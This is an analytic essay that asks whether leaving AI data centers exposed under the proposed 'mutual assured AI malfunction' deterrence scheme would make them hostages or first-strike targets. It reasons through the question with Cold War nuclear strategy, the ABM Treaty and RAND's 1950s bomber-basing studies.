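# Exposed AI data centers: hostages that deter or targets that invite a first strike

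## The proposal to keep AI data centers open to attack

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed standoff in which great powers deter one another from racing to dominance in artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack. A threat of sabotage works only while the target stays within reach, so the proposal includes an agreement between rival states not to fortify their largest AI data centers. "Agreed exposure" here means an understanding between rivals not to harden or hide such projects.

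If the United States and China reached that understanding and kept it, their largest AI sites would stand above ground, undefended, at locations both governments know. In a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan or a report that one side is a few months from a decisive AI system, each government could destroy the other's best AI sites within hours. The risk of losing such expensive sites may make both governments careful, but it may also push each to strike while its own sites are still standing. Many Cold War strategists thought that leaving cities exposed encouraged restraint, while leaving bomber bases exposed invited attack. The case for agreed exposure depends a good deal on whether data centers are more like cities or bomber bases.

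### Compute, deterrence and the first strike

Compute means the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house those chips. During a training run, many thousands of chips work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust the numbers inside a model until its output improves. Those numbers are the model weights, and their owner can store a copy elsewhere. A strike that wrecks a data center therefore destroys the chips but may not destroy the model.

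Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College wrote for the Modern War Institute in June 2026 that the clusters used to train AI models can contain 100,000 or more graphics chips, and that a single training run could soon draw a gigawatt, enough to power a city. They list an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana, and a proposed campus in Utah with its own gas pipeline and nine-gigawatt power station. They write that such projects concentrate economic and military value in "a handful of fixed sites."

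Deterrence means persuading a rival that an action isn't worth taking. A state can do this by punishment, which means threatening to hurt the rival afterward, or by denial, which means making sure the rival's attempt will fail. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends punishment to protect American AI. Washington would commit in advance to sanctions or diplomatic consequences for anyone who steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The agenda calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap.

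MAIM deters mostly by denial, since a government that expects saboteurs to ruin its project has less reason to begin it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, insist that the scheme needs no retaliation and does not even require the victim to know who did the damage. But an exposed data center can also work as a hostage, something its owner values and leaves within a rival's reach, so that the owner has reason not to provoke the rival. This is deterrence by punishment, and it requires only that the owner would hate to lose the data center, whereas denial requires the data center to matter to the AI race.

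The remaining terms come from nuclear strategy. A first strike is an attack that opens a war, above all one that aims to disarm the other side. A second strike is the retaliation that a country launches with whatever forces survived. Strategists also separate two motives for going first:

- A preemptive attack comes from the belief that the enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967, as Egyptian forces massed in the Sinai.
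- A preventive attack comes from the belief that the enemy will become too strong later. Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in 1981 fits here.

In writing on MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "preventive sabotage," while Hendrycks and Khoja call the same thing preemption. By the ordinary distinction, most of it is preventive, because the target is a project that has not yet given its owner a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja would resist that description because they consider a bid for dominance through AI an imminent threat already, one that a rival could reasonably treat as an act of war.

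First-strike stability exists when neither side does better by attacking first, even in a crisis. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021) summarized the standard Cold War explanation for this stability, which is that neither government could have enough incentive to use nuclear weapons first because both societies were vulnerable to nuclear retaliation.

A small piece of algebra shows what else that account takes for granted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the choice facing a nuclear power as follows. Let V be the value of disarming the enemy, π the probability that a first strike succeeds in doing so, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of mounting the attack. Waiting has a value of about zero, because the country survives and nothing changes. Striking and waiting come out equal when

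πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so a strike pays only if the prize exceeds the threshold

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, a first strike with a one-in-ten chance of disarming the enemy has a threshold of 910, and hardly any prize is worth the risk. If the chance is nine in ten, the threshold drops to about 12. It drops because the enemy's weapons are less likely to survive, even though retaliation would be just as terrible in both cases.

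*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) concluded, compatibly, that in the real arsenals of its day the types of weapons and how each side based them affected stability more than the totals did, and that cutting the totals alone might reduce stability. The algebra also makes waiting look better than it is. A government whose own forces are vulnerable cannot count on surviving if it holds back, because the enemy may be making the same calculation. In a passage that the Hudson Institute reproduces, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described two sides both open to a first strike as "a very unstable situation" and said that a minor crisis or an accident could turn it into war.

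### Why rivals would sabotage the leader

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, then director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that they were warning Washington against a crash program to build superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

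Hendrycks and colleagues make this proposal because they expect a government that is behind in AI to disable a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait and see. A rival that builds superintelligence and controls it can dominate everyone else, and a rival that loses control of it puts everyone in danger, so the government's survival is threatened either way.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most likely route to a runaway lead is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. The first country to achieve this might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, and might then develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. They add that promises would not help much, since Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful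 use.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits survives, with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. A country that waits while its rival wins this race ends up with roughly nothing, and it can't threaten a second strike because the winner dominates in every domain. The paper models the decision to race, not the decision to sabotage, but the poor payoff from waiting motivates both. The argument depends on the strong assumption that the winner takes everything. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. If he is right, waiting is far less dangerous and the pressure to attack mostly goes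 away.

Schmidt gave a blunter version in a TED talk in April 2025. In Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, a transcript of the talk, he plays a villain six months behind the leader. The villain first tries to steal the leader's code, then to plant people inside the company, then to tamper with the model. When none of this works, his next step is to "Bomb your data center." Schmidt added that "legitimate people" already thought preemption was the only solution.

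The ladder of escalation that Hendrycks and colleagues lay out has much the same shape:

- espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far along it is
- covert sabotage, which sets the project back while the saboteur stays hidden
- overt cyberattacks, which disrupt the work in plain view
- physical strikes on data centers, which they think are probably unnecessary
- wider hostilities, or threats against things the rival values that have nothing to do with AI

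They want both sides to discuss these rungs in advance, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks have failed to establish what a state will not tolerate, that state can use a minor attack to signal that its rival has crossed a line.

In the questions and answers that accompany *Superintelligence Strategy*, its authors deny that they are advocating attacks. The denial is fair as far as it goes, but the paper contains both a forecast and a piece of advice, and readers have often run them together. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, pulls them apart. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The forecast is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. Delaney breaks it into three claims and puts a probability on each:

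- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70%).
- Given that, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- Given both, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the estimates gives roughly 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a forecast can be less likely than not even when each step looks plausible.

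The advice is that governments should want this standoff and help make it stable. Leaving data centers exposed by agreement is part of that advice, but it does not follow from the forecast, because an American official who fully expected Chinese sabotage might decide to fortify the data centers instead. Delaney accordingly lists two opposite sets of policies. Someone who prefers the standoff would build data centers in remote places and stop short of the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see in and could sabotage a project by computer instead of by missile. Someone who prefers an American lead would harden the sites, spread training across many of them, and promise severe retaliation.

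### Why the sites are hard to bury

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would find it very difficult to protect its AI project. They argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, so the state would have to build underground. They estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is harder than cooling a small bunker, and replacing its chips later would be awkward. Rivals would have years to interfere with construction, and spies and hackers would remain a danger after the site was finished.

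People with no stake in MAIM also report that large data centers are hard to put underground. Semafor described a company that builds shelters 200 feet down, with concrete walls nine feet thick, modeled on Cold War Atlas-F missile silos. These shelters can hold a good deal of data, but some data centers cover millions of square feet and would be difficult to fit in them. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, found the industry newly interested in building underground after drone strikes on several Amazon facilities, but still called it an expensive solution for a specialized niche. Such a bunker might well protect a copy of a model's weights, but it would not protect the hundred thousand chips used to train the model.

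All this shows that fortification is slow and costly, but not that it is impossible. If it were impossible, nobody would need an agreement against it, yet Hendrycks and colleagues call for "formal understandings" between AI powers not to fortify their projects. They reason that the standoff holds only while both sides remain open to sabotage. A country that starts digging today could have a protected site some years from now, and its rival would have to decide whether to act before the site was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and argue that a state that hardens its AI projects and refuses to negotiate has shown its hostile intentions, so the others could justifiably consider stronger measures.

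### Two precedents that pull apart

That idea has a nuclear precedent, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles, which kept both populations exposed to retaliation. The proposed understandings would similarly keep data centers exposed to attack.

They also advise building large data centers far from population centers, as the superpowers did with missile silos. The silos were placed in remote areas so that an attack on them would not also be an attack on a city. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an article in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, describes the advice as putting data centers where rivals could have them "safely targeted." Cheap energy is pushing construction toward remote areas regardless of strategy. Vogt and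 Kollars report that developers plan to build 67% of new American facilities in rural areas.

Each analogy is reasonable, but together they give a data center two incompatible roles. A city is a countervalue target, which an enemy attacks because its owner values it, while a missile silo is a counterforce target, which an enemy attacks because its owner could use it against him. In terms of the threshold above, leaving a city open keeps D high and makes a first strike look worse, while leaving a missile open raises π and makes a first strike look better. The silos are also an odd precedent for agreed exposure. The governments that built them chose remote places, as MAIM now advises for data centers, but they also encased the silos in concrete to survive an attack, which is the reverse of MAIM's advice to leave data centers exposed.

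*Superintelligence Strategy* describes data centers both as hostages and as military targets. When it argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI, it warns that the site would be "vulnerable to preemptive attack," as a strategist might say of a bomber base. When it argues for MAIM, it says the same vulnerability keeps the peace. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats data centers as military targets, comparing clusters of them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts Cold War deterrence, because the nuclear peace rested on secure second strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja now call the parallel with MAD a teaching device and base their case on the particular features of AI. Even so, the proposal that a country leave its most valuable machines undefended needs some reason to think that an enemy in a crisis would see them as hostages rather than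 as weapons it could still destroy in time.

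## Cities as hostages, weapons as targets

Strictly speaking, "countervalue" and "counterforce" describe an attacker's reason for choosing a target rather than the target itself. A countervalue attack is meant to hurt the target's owner, while a counterforce attack is meant to take away the owner's means of fighting. A port that ships grain and refuels submarines could be attacked for either reason.

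The economist Thomas Schelling explained this distinction most clearly in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he separated brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force overcomes an enemy's strength, and it succeeds when used. The power to hurt acts on what the enemy wants and fears, and it succeeds best when held in reserve, because the enemy yields to avoid damage still to come. The enemy must also believe that he will escape the pain if he behaves. Schelling wrote that hostages represent the power to hurt "in its purest form."

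The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. The Germans at Verdun in 1916 were using brute force if they killed French soldiers to clear an obstacle, but coercion if they killed them to make the loss of young men unbearable to France. The casualty lists would have looked alike in either case. Schelling's other example is the bombing of London in 1940. Londoners experienced it as pain and fear, while Churchill, who was not going to give in over a few casualties, saw it as a problem of broken transport and people arriving late for work.

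### From "no cities" to assured destruction

In the mid-1950s, American policy rested on massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with an all-out nuclear attack. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, proposed a different approach in a June 1962 speech at the University of Michigan (McNamara 1962, *McNamara's “No Cities” Speech*). He said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim mainly to destroy the enemy's forces and spare his civilians, while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society if driven to it. That reserve, he said, would give Moscow "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities."

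That speech combines a policy of attacking the enemy's forces, to destroy them before they can do harm, with a policy of sparing the enemy's cities, to keep them at the attacker's mercy. Schelling insisted on judging the two separately in a later chapter of *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) excerpts at length. He found the second policy in Thucydides, where King Archidamus of Sparta urges his side to treat the enemy's farmland as a hostage and spare it for as long as possible.

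The two policies can also conflict. A government holding cities hostage wants its enemy to stay calm, informed and in control of its own forces. A campaign against those forces is confusing, may wreck the enemy's chain of command, and gives the enemy a reason to fire its missiles at cities before it loses them.

McNamara warned that the small nuclear forces of individual European allies, though aimed at cities, would invite a preemptive first strike if they were weak and vulnerable and an enemy thought their owner might well use them alone. So whether a weapon attracts attack depends on how well it would survive as well as on what it can hit.

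Few people liked the speech. Peace movements thought McNamara was making nuclear war acceptable, some military critics thought he was making it seem mild, and the French took the speech as an attack on their independent nuclear force. He soon played down the idea and turned to assured destruction, although planning for limited nuclear war continued.

McNamara (1967), in *“Mutual Deterrence” Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, defined assured destruction as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. Under this definition, a country deters by threatening the enemy's cities, and it can keep doing so only while its own weapons can survive such a strike.

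American officials defined unacceptable damage as the destruction of 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a State Department summary of the period. Pentagon analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200 warheads, the figures rose to 21 and 72 percent, and beyond that each added warhead would do progressively less additional damage. The standard was McNamara's judgment, which the president and Congress accepted.

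### The balance of terror as an exchange of hostages

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a stable balance of terror as a modern version of the old practice of giving hostages. Rulers used to hand over people, often members of their own families, to make distrustful partners believe their promises. Missiles made the handover unnecessary because each government could now threaten the other's people in their own country. No court could enforce a bargain between Washington and Moscow, so hostages might be the only way for them to make one.

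For Schelling, holding cities hostage keeps the balance stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compared the superpowers to two men with revolvers in the Old West. Either could kill the other, but nothing assured that both would die, so each had a reason to shoot first. That reason would disappear if both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim.

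This is why Schelling thought that weapons able to hurt only people gave no reason to strike first, and called them "profoundly defensive." Take a missile that is safe from attack but too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. If its owner fires first, he kills a great many people but leaves every enemy missile intact, and the enemy replies in full. If he waits, he loses nothing, because the missile can do the same damage later. An accurate missile does give its owner a reason to fire first, because it may destroy an enemy weapon in its silo, and if he waits, the silo may be empty.

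Schelling (1960) knew how odd this sounded. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, he remarked that "inhumane" weapons acquire a kind of virtue because they give neither side a temptation to strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argued that if missile submarines proved impossible to find, Americans should be glad for the Soviet Union to have them too, since a government that doesn't fear for its own deterrent has less reason to shoot early. He thought the US Navy should keep looking for ways to detect submarines, but that everyone should hope it failed. He also quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie on the possible need for "super-dirty bombs," which would make the few weapons that survived a first strike more frightening.

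All of this depends on the weapon being safe from attack. An inaccurate missile in the open is useless for disarming anyone, but its owner may still have to fire it early or lose it. Schelling therefore put very vulnerable weapons in the same class as weapons built to destroy other weapons, and wrote that both signal to the enemy that their owner expects to strike first. He wanted negotiators to start with exposed weapons and get each side either to protect them or to give them up. He wanted to guarantee the safety of weapons rather than people, partly because a bomber or missile could be kept out of the enemy's reach, while a city like Chicago couldn't be hidden or buried.

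So Schelling's version of the nuclear peace needed exposed populations and protected weapons at the same time.

### How the ABM Treaty kept populations exposed

Missile defense threatened this arrangement by protecting cities that were supposed to stay exposed. In a 1964 memorandum held by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, McNamara assumed that both superpowers wanted to be able to destroy the other after suffering a first strike, and to limit the damage to themselves if war came anyway. One side's pursuit of the second objective interfered with the other's pursuit of the first. Soviet planners could no longer count on destroying any American city that a defense could save, and they could respond by building more missiles.

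The Office of the Historian reports that Pentagon studies projected very many deaths on both sides whether the United States defended no cities, 25 cities or about 52.

Article I of the 1972 treaty, in the text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, bars both governments from deploying anti-ballistic missile systems to defend their national territory, or from laying the base for such a defense. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with limits on their size and location so that they could not grow into a nationwide shield. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* adds that the parties gave up sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems.

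The treaty left nearly every city open to missile attack but allowed some defense of weapons. It also let both sides encase missiles in concrete and hide them at sea, which they did. So the precedent that advocates of MAIM cite is narrower than a general agreement to stay vulnerable.

The treaty also formally accepted a vulnerability that neither government knew how to end. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky made this argument in an October 1973 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the mutual-hostage relationship between America and Russia. According to a 1974 summary in the Congressional Record, he held that neither technology nor strategy could get the two countries out of it. If Panofsky was right, the signatories gave up fairly little. Governments that agreed not to fortify data centers would be giving up defenses they could actually build, and each would have to trust the other not to start building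 them.

Even the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the easier bargain, let a party withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew six months later.

### Three questions that tell a hostage from a target

Hostages can also help companies trust each other when a contract can't cover everything, as Williamson (1983) explained in *Credible Commitments*. One firm may have to make an irreversible, specialized investment for a partner, who could then take advantage of the firm. The partner's promise not to do so becomes believable if it puts up something it will lose by cheating.

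Williamson argues that a good hostage is valuable to the giver and worthless to the holder. A holder who wants the hostage for itself has a reason to claim falsely that the giver broke the agreement. A family portrait is therefore safer collateral than a bar of gold, provided nobody outside the family would pay for it.

The first condition can fail too. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells a story from the civil war in twelfth-century England. King Stephen granted a truce to a besieged lord, John Marshall, and took John's second son, William, to guarantee his surrender. John used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill William, John answered that he had another son and could father more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. Friedman concludes that the king had overestimated how much John valued William.

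Putting Williamson's conditions together with Schelling's gives a test for anything a rival can reach:

1. Does the owner value it?
2. Does the holder gain nothing by destroying it except the owner's pain?
3. Can the owner still retaliate once it is gone?

If the answer to all three questions is clearly yes, the asset is a hostage, and the side threatening it is better off not destroying it. In the first-strike threshold, a no to the second question adds to the prize V, because the attack brings a military gain. A no to the third raises π, the chance that the attacker disarms the victim and escapes punishment.

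| Thing at risk | Does the owner value it? | Does the holder gain only the owner's pain? | Can the owner still retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Yes | Nearly | Yes, if the weapons are elsewhere and survive |
| Missile silo | Yes, as a weapon | No | Only if enough other weapons survive |
| Arms factory | Yes | In a short war, yes; in a long one, no | Yes, with weapons already built |
| Command center | Yes | No | Uncertain |
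| City beside a bomber base | Yes | No | Only if enough other weapons survive |

Cities are the standard example of a hostage, but even with cities, planners had to guess what a foreign government could not bear to lose. In a 1964 review of American nuclear war plans, published by the National Security Archive (2018), the Pentagon's Joint Staff struggled to set a goal for China. Because about 84 percent of the Chinese lived in the countryside, killing 30 percent of the population, or 212 million people, would have taken an "exorbitant weight of effort." The planners suggested a lower goal of 30 cities and half of the country's industrial floor space, which they judged would be enough to end China as a viable nation.

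For the silo, the answer to the third question depends on how many weapons the attacker can destroy at once. Losing one silo out of a thousand hardly affects retaliation. In 1967, by McNamara's count, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers underground and 656 launchers on submarines. Destroying every silo would have helped a Soviet attacker by reducing the number of missiles that could hit the Soviet Union, but the United States could still have retaliated from its submarines.

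Whether an arms factory is more like a weapon or a hostage depends on how long the war lasts. Bombing it can help win a war of several years by cutting the supply of tanks and missiles. But in a nuclear war that might end within days, the factory's future output is irrelevant and its loss is mostly economic pain. Of the five cases, this is probably the closest to an AI data center, whose status would also depend a good deal on how soon its owner could turn its output into power.

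Command centers are harder to classify. In 1964 the Joint Staff wanted to move Soviet nuclear control centers outside major cities up the target list, to disrupt an attack early. In passages that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling calls the choice a dilemma, because attacking the enemy's leadership may weaken his forces but may also remove the only people who could order them to stop. An attacker also could not assume that killing the leaders would prevent retaliation. In March 1964 President Johnson approved instructions to be used if a Soviet surprise attack had set off nuclear weapons on American soil and nobody could reach him or his successors. American commanders could then launch an all-out attack on the whole communist bloc, including countries that had taken no part.

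An enemy cannot destroy the bombers and keep the city as a hostage if the two are close enough together. This explains the last row of the table, which looks perverse because the city is the same. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's declassified *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) shows how little it might have helped to avoid targeting cities. It estimated that a Soviet first strike without warning would kill 56 million Americans if aimed only at military targets and 75 million if also aimed at cities and industry, so about three-quarters of the deaths would have occurred even if only military targets were struck.

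### Iklé's objection, and the real war plans

Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Presidents Nixon and Ford, attacked the scheme in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1973. Michael Krepon's appreciation, *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), quotes the main passages. Iklé thought the language of deterrence had dulled people's moral sense. He suggested that "assured genocide" would be a more honest name for assured destruction, because it relied on "the mass killing of hostages," which the world had condemned since the Dark Ages.

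Iklé also thought the method was fragile. It depended on a sane leader in control of his forces, and Churchill had admitted in 1955 that the deterrent did not cover lunatics, or a dictator in the mood of Hitler in his last dugout. Nobody could rule out a fatal accident or an unauthorized launch. Iklé wanted missile defenses, more accurate weapons, and an end to plans for prompt retaliation, which leave no time to find out whether a warning was a mistake.

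Panofsky answered that the hostage relationship could not be wished away, which addresses feasibility but not the moral charge. Krepon observes that arms controllers mostly accept Iklé's diagnosis but disagree with him about missile defense. Iklé and Schelling disagree less about prompt retaliation than they seem to. A government whose weapons would survive an attack can take a day to check what happened, so Iklé's slower response depends on the same protected forces that Schelling wanted.

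The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) rejects population targeting but summarizes the practical case for it. Supporters argue that cities are few, soft and easy to hit, so a modest force is enough to threaten them, while a counterforce threat needs many weapons and makes the opponent fear for his own deterrent. Schelling himself pointed out that a kidnapper who returns his victim unharmed has not committed a nonviolent act. His point limits another defense that supporters might offer, that no hostage dies if the threat works.

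The victim might also not carry out the threat. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea of deterring Soviet nuclear use by threatening to annihilate Soviet society when doing so would also destroy the West. After a limited attack, the victim would still have a great deal to lose, and so an obvious reason to hold back. Williamson's good hostage has the same flaw, since a holder who gains nothing by destroying it may not do so. A doubtful threat still deters, but much less. In the earlier example of the first-strike threshold, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of success needed a prize of 910. If he thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that his victim would retaliate, the expected damage falls from 100 to 10 and the threshold falls to 100.

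The historical objection is that war planners never separated the two kinds of target. The American war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), divided its targets into nuclear forces, other military forces, and urban and industrial areas. According to the National Security Archive, the 1964 guidance offered two preemptive and three retaliatory options. Only one of the five targeted cities, and it targeted military forces as well. In 1969 even the smallest option called for about 1,750 nuclear weapons against Soviet nuclear forces. The Defense Department estimated that a strike on military targets alone would kill 55 million people in the Soviet Union, and that one including cities would kill 70 million.

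*Nuclear Myth-Busting* concludes that city bombing is not central to nuclear deterrence. It notes that American targeting covered far more than cities after the late 1950s, and that officials have said publicly since the early 1970s that they do not target populations as such. The United States now speaks of threatening the assets an adversary values most, and France of threatening "centers of power." This language somewhat weakens Iklé's moral charge, because it allows for hostages that are not people.

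Defenders of the distinction can fairly reply that McNamara used assured destruction mainly to decide how many weapons to buy, and that cities spared on the first day could still be bombed later. The plan also reflected the distinction. The Joint Staff kept cities in a separate option because an attack that always included them might automatically lead to the destruction of American cities. It assigned forces that could survive and wait, in practice submarines, to target cities, and missiles that could react quickly to target the enemy's nuclear forces.

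But the same guidance makes it hard to credit the nuclear peace to exposed cities alone. While both populations were exposed, American planners kept options for striking Soviet forces first if they had warning of an attack, and Soviet leaders feared such a strike. Heavy and medium bomber bases came first on the list of urgent targets, followed by missile sites without protective silos.

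## The bomber-base studies of the 1950s

By the time American planners made Soviet bomber bases their most urgent targets, RAND analysts had spent years working out how few bombs it would take to destroy America's own bombers on the ground. Much of the argument that vulnerable forces invite attack comes from that work.

The bomber-base studies began in the summer of 1951, when the headquarters staff of the US Air Force put some questions to RAND, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). Albert Wohlstetter took them on with Fred Hoffman, R. J. Lutz and Henry Rowen. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked them to hurry. They finished in 1953, summarized their results in a staff report, R-244-S, and briefed Air Force commands on it.

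Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues published the full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), in April 1954. It began with the limited range of the B-47, the jet that made up most of the bomber force planned for 1956. A B-47 could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling, but bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, had therefore planned to keep most of them in peacetime at about 30 bases in the United States and to move nearly all the B-47s overseas once war began.

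Putting bases close to the Soviet Union saved money on range. The alternative was to refuel B-47s in the air, and a force that relied on tankers cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as at its normal radius, and ten times as much at 5,200. But Soviet bombers could reach nearby bases just as easily, and the crews on the ground would have very little warning. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. Wohlstetter and his colleagues therefore had to count the bombers that would be destroyed before they could take off, and their study shifted from the cost of range to how much of the force would survive.

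### Pricing four ways to base a bomber

They compared four systems:

- advanced overseas bases, close to the Soviet Union, where the bombers would live between strikes
- intermediate overseas bases, farther back
- bases in the United States, with tankers refueling the bombers in the air
- bases in the United States, with short refueling stops on the ground overseas

In the study's scenario, the Soviet Union struck first, and each system had to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets while under attack. Wohlstetter and colleagues then added up the three-year cost of bombers, tankers, bases and defenses, including equipment the Air Force already owned and replacements for bombers that Soviet fighters shot down or Soviet bombs destroyed on the ground. The table gives their results for the B-47 when the Soviet Union used about 30, 120 or 240 atomic bombs against SAC.

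| Basing system | 30 bombs | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | $32.5 billion; 580 replacements for ground losses | $47.1 billion; 1,500 replacements | $64.4 billion; 3,020 replacements |
| Intermediate overseas bases around the Soviet Union | $36.1 billion; 140 replacements | $54.3 billion; 980 replacements | – |
| US bases, air refueling | $40.1 billion; 22 replacements | $45.9 billion; 256 replacements | $63.7 billion; 977 replacements |
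| US bases, refueling stops overseas | $22.4 billion; 40 replacements | $26.4 billion; 395 replacements | $34.3 billion; 913 replacements |

If the attack used 120 bombs, the Air Force would have to buy 2,793 B-47s to carry out its mission from advanced overseas bases, and 1,500 of them would only replace aircraft lost on the ground. It would need 1,625, including 395 replacements for ground losses, if the bombers flew from the United States and stopped overseas for fuel. Basing the bombers overseas would cost $20.7 billion more. The 1,105 additional ground losses, at about $9.8 million a bomber, account for $10.8 billion of that, slightly more than half. Most of the rest is for operating and defending the overseas bases.

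Heavier attacks widen the gap. As the attack grows from 30 bombs to 240, the cost of the advanced overseas system almost doubles, while the cost of the system with refueling stops rises by about half. Part of the difference comes from assuming that, in the heaviest attack, the Soviet Union would strike twice for each strike from the overseas bases, but the pattern is already clear at 120 bombs. The pattern mattered because the analysts, by their own admission, did not reliably know what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956. They described overseas basing as a gamble that Soviet capabilities would be low and stay low.

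Refueling bombers at vulnerable bases cost much less than stationing them there, partly because a bomber would spend only two or three hours on the ground near Soviet territory. Air Force intelligence thought that the Soviet Union would need at least four and a half hours to notice bombers landing in Britain, order an attack and reach them. SAC could also use the bases irregularly and send decoys, so that Soviet bombs would mostly fall on empty runways. Runways are also hard to destroy. To be 80 percent confident of closing 35 out of 60 refueling bases, the Soviet Union would have to drop about 300 bombs, each able to wreck pavement 1,000 feet away.

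Moving the bombers halfway back didn't solve the problem. The intermediate bases were still outside the radar network that protected the United States, so crews would not have had enough warning to fly the aircraft away. The greater distance reduced the number of raids the Soviet Union could mount, which would have helped against ordinary explosives. It helped little against atomic weapons, because a single bomb could destroy most of the aircraft at a base.

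Bases in the United States were also vulnerable. A surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47s there, but with adequate warning the losses would fall below 20 percent. So the recommended system depended on radar that gave enough warning at home and on keeping the bombers' stays overseas short.

### Missiles take away the warning

Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, an internal paper dated two months before R-266, estimated that improved radar near the bases might give two and a half to three minutes' notice of a ballistic missile attack, which "would barely permit even prayer." About 150 missiles could destroy more than 80 percent of the American strategic bombers with 95 percent confidence.

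Spreading aircraft around a base hardly helped. It cut the losses from a given number of missiles by about a third at best. Shelters did much better, for a reason that the standard formula for hitting a small target makes plain. Let R be the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the aircraft, and let E be the missile's typical error, the distance from the aiming point within which half of the missiles land. The chance of destroying the aircraft is

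P = 1 − 0.5^((R/E)²).

The early missile they considered carried a half-megaton warhead and had a typical error of three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet. It could destroy a bomber in the open from 17,400 feet away, which gave it about a 47 percent chance of destroying its target. An underground shelter built to withstand a blast pressure of 55 pounds per square inch would reduce the lethal radius to 3,600 feet and the chance to under 3 percent. If the shelter were so strong that only the crater could destroy it, the radius would fall to 600 feet and the chance to less than a tenth of one percent. The chance falls faster than the radius because it depends on the square of the ratio of lethal radius to typical error.

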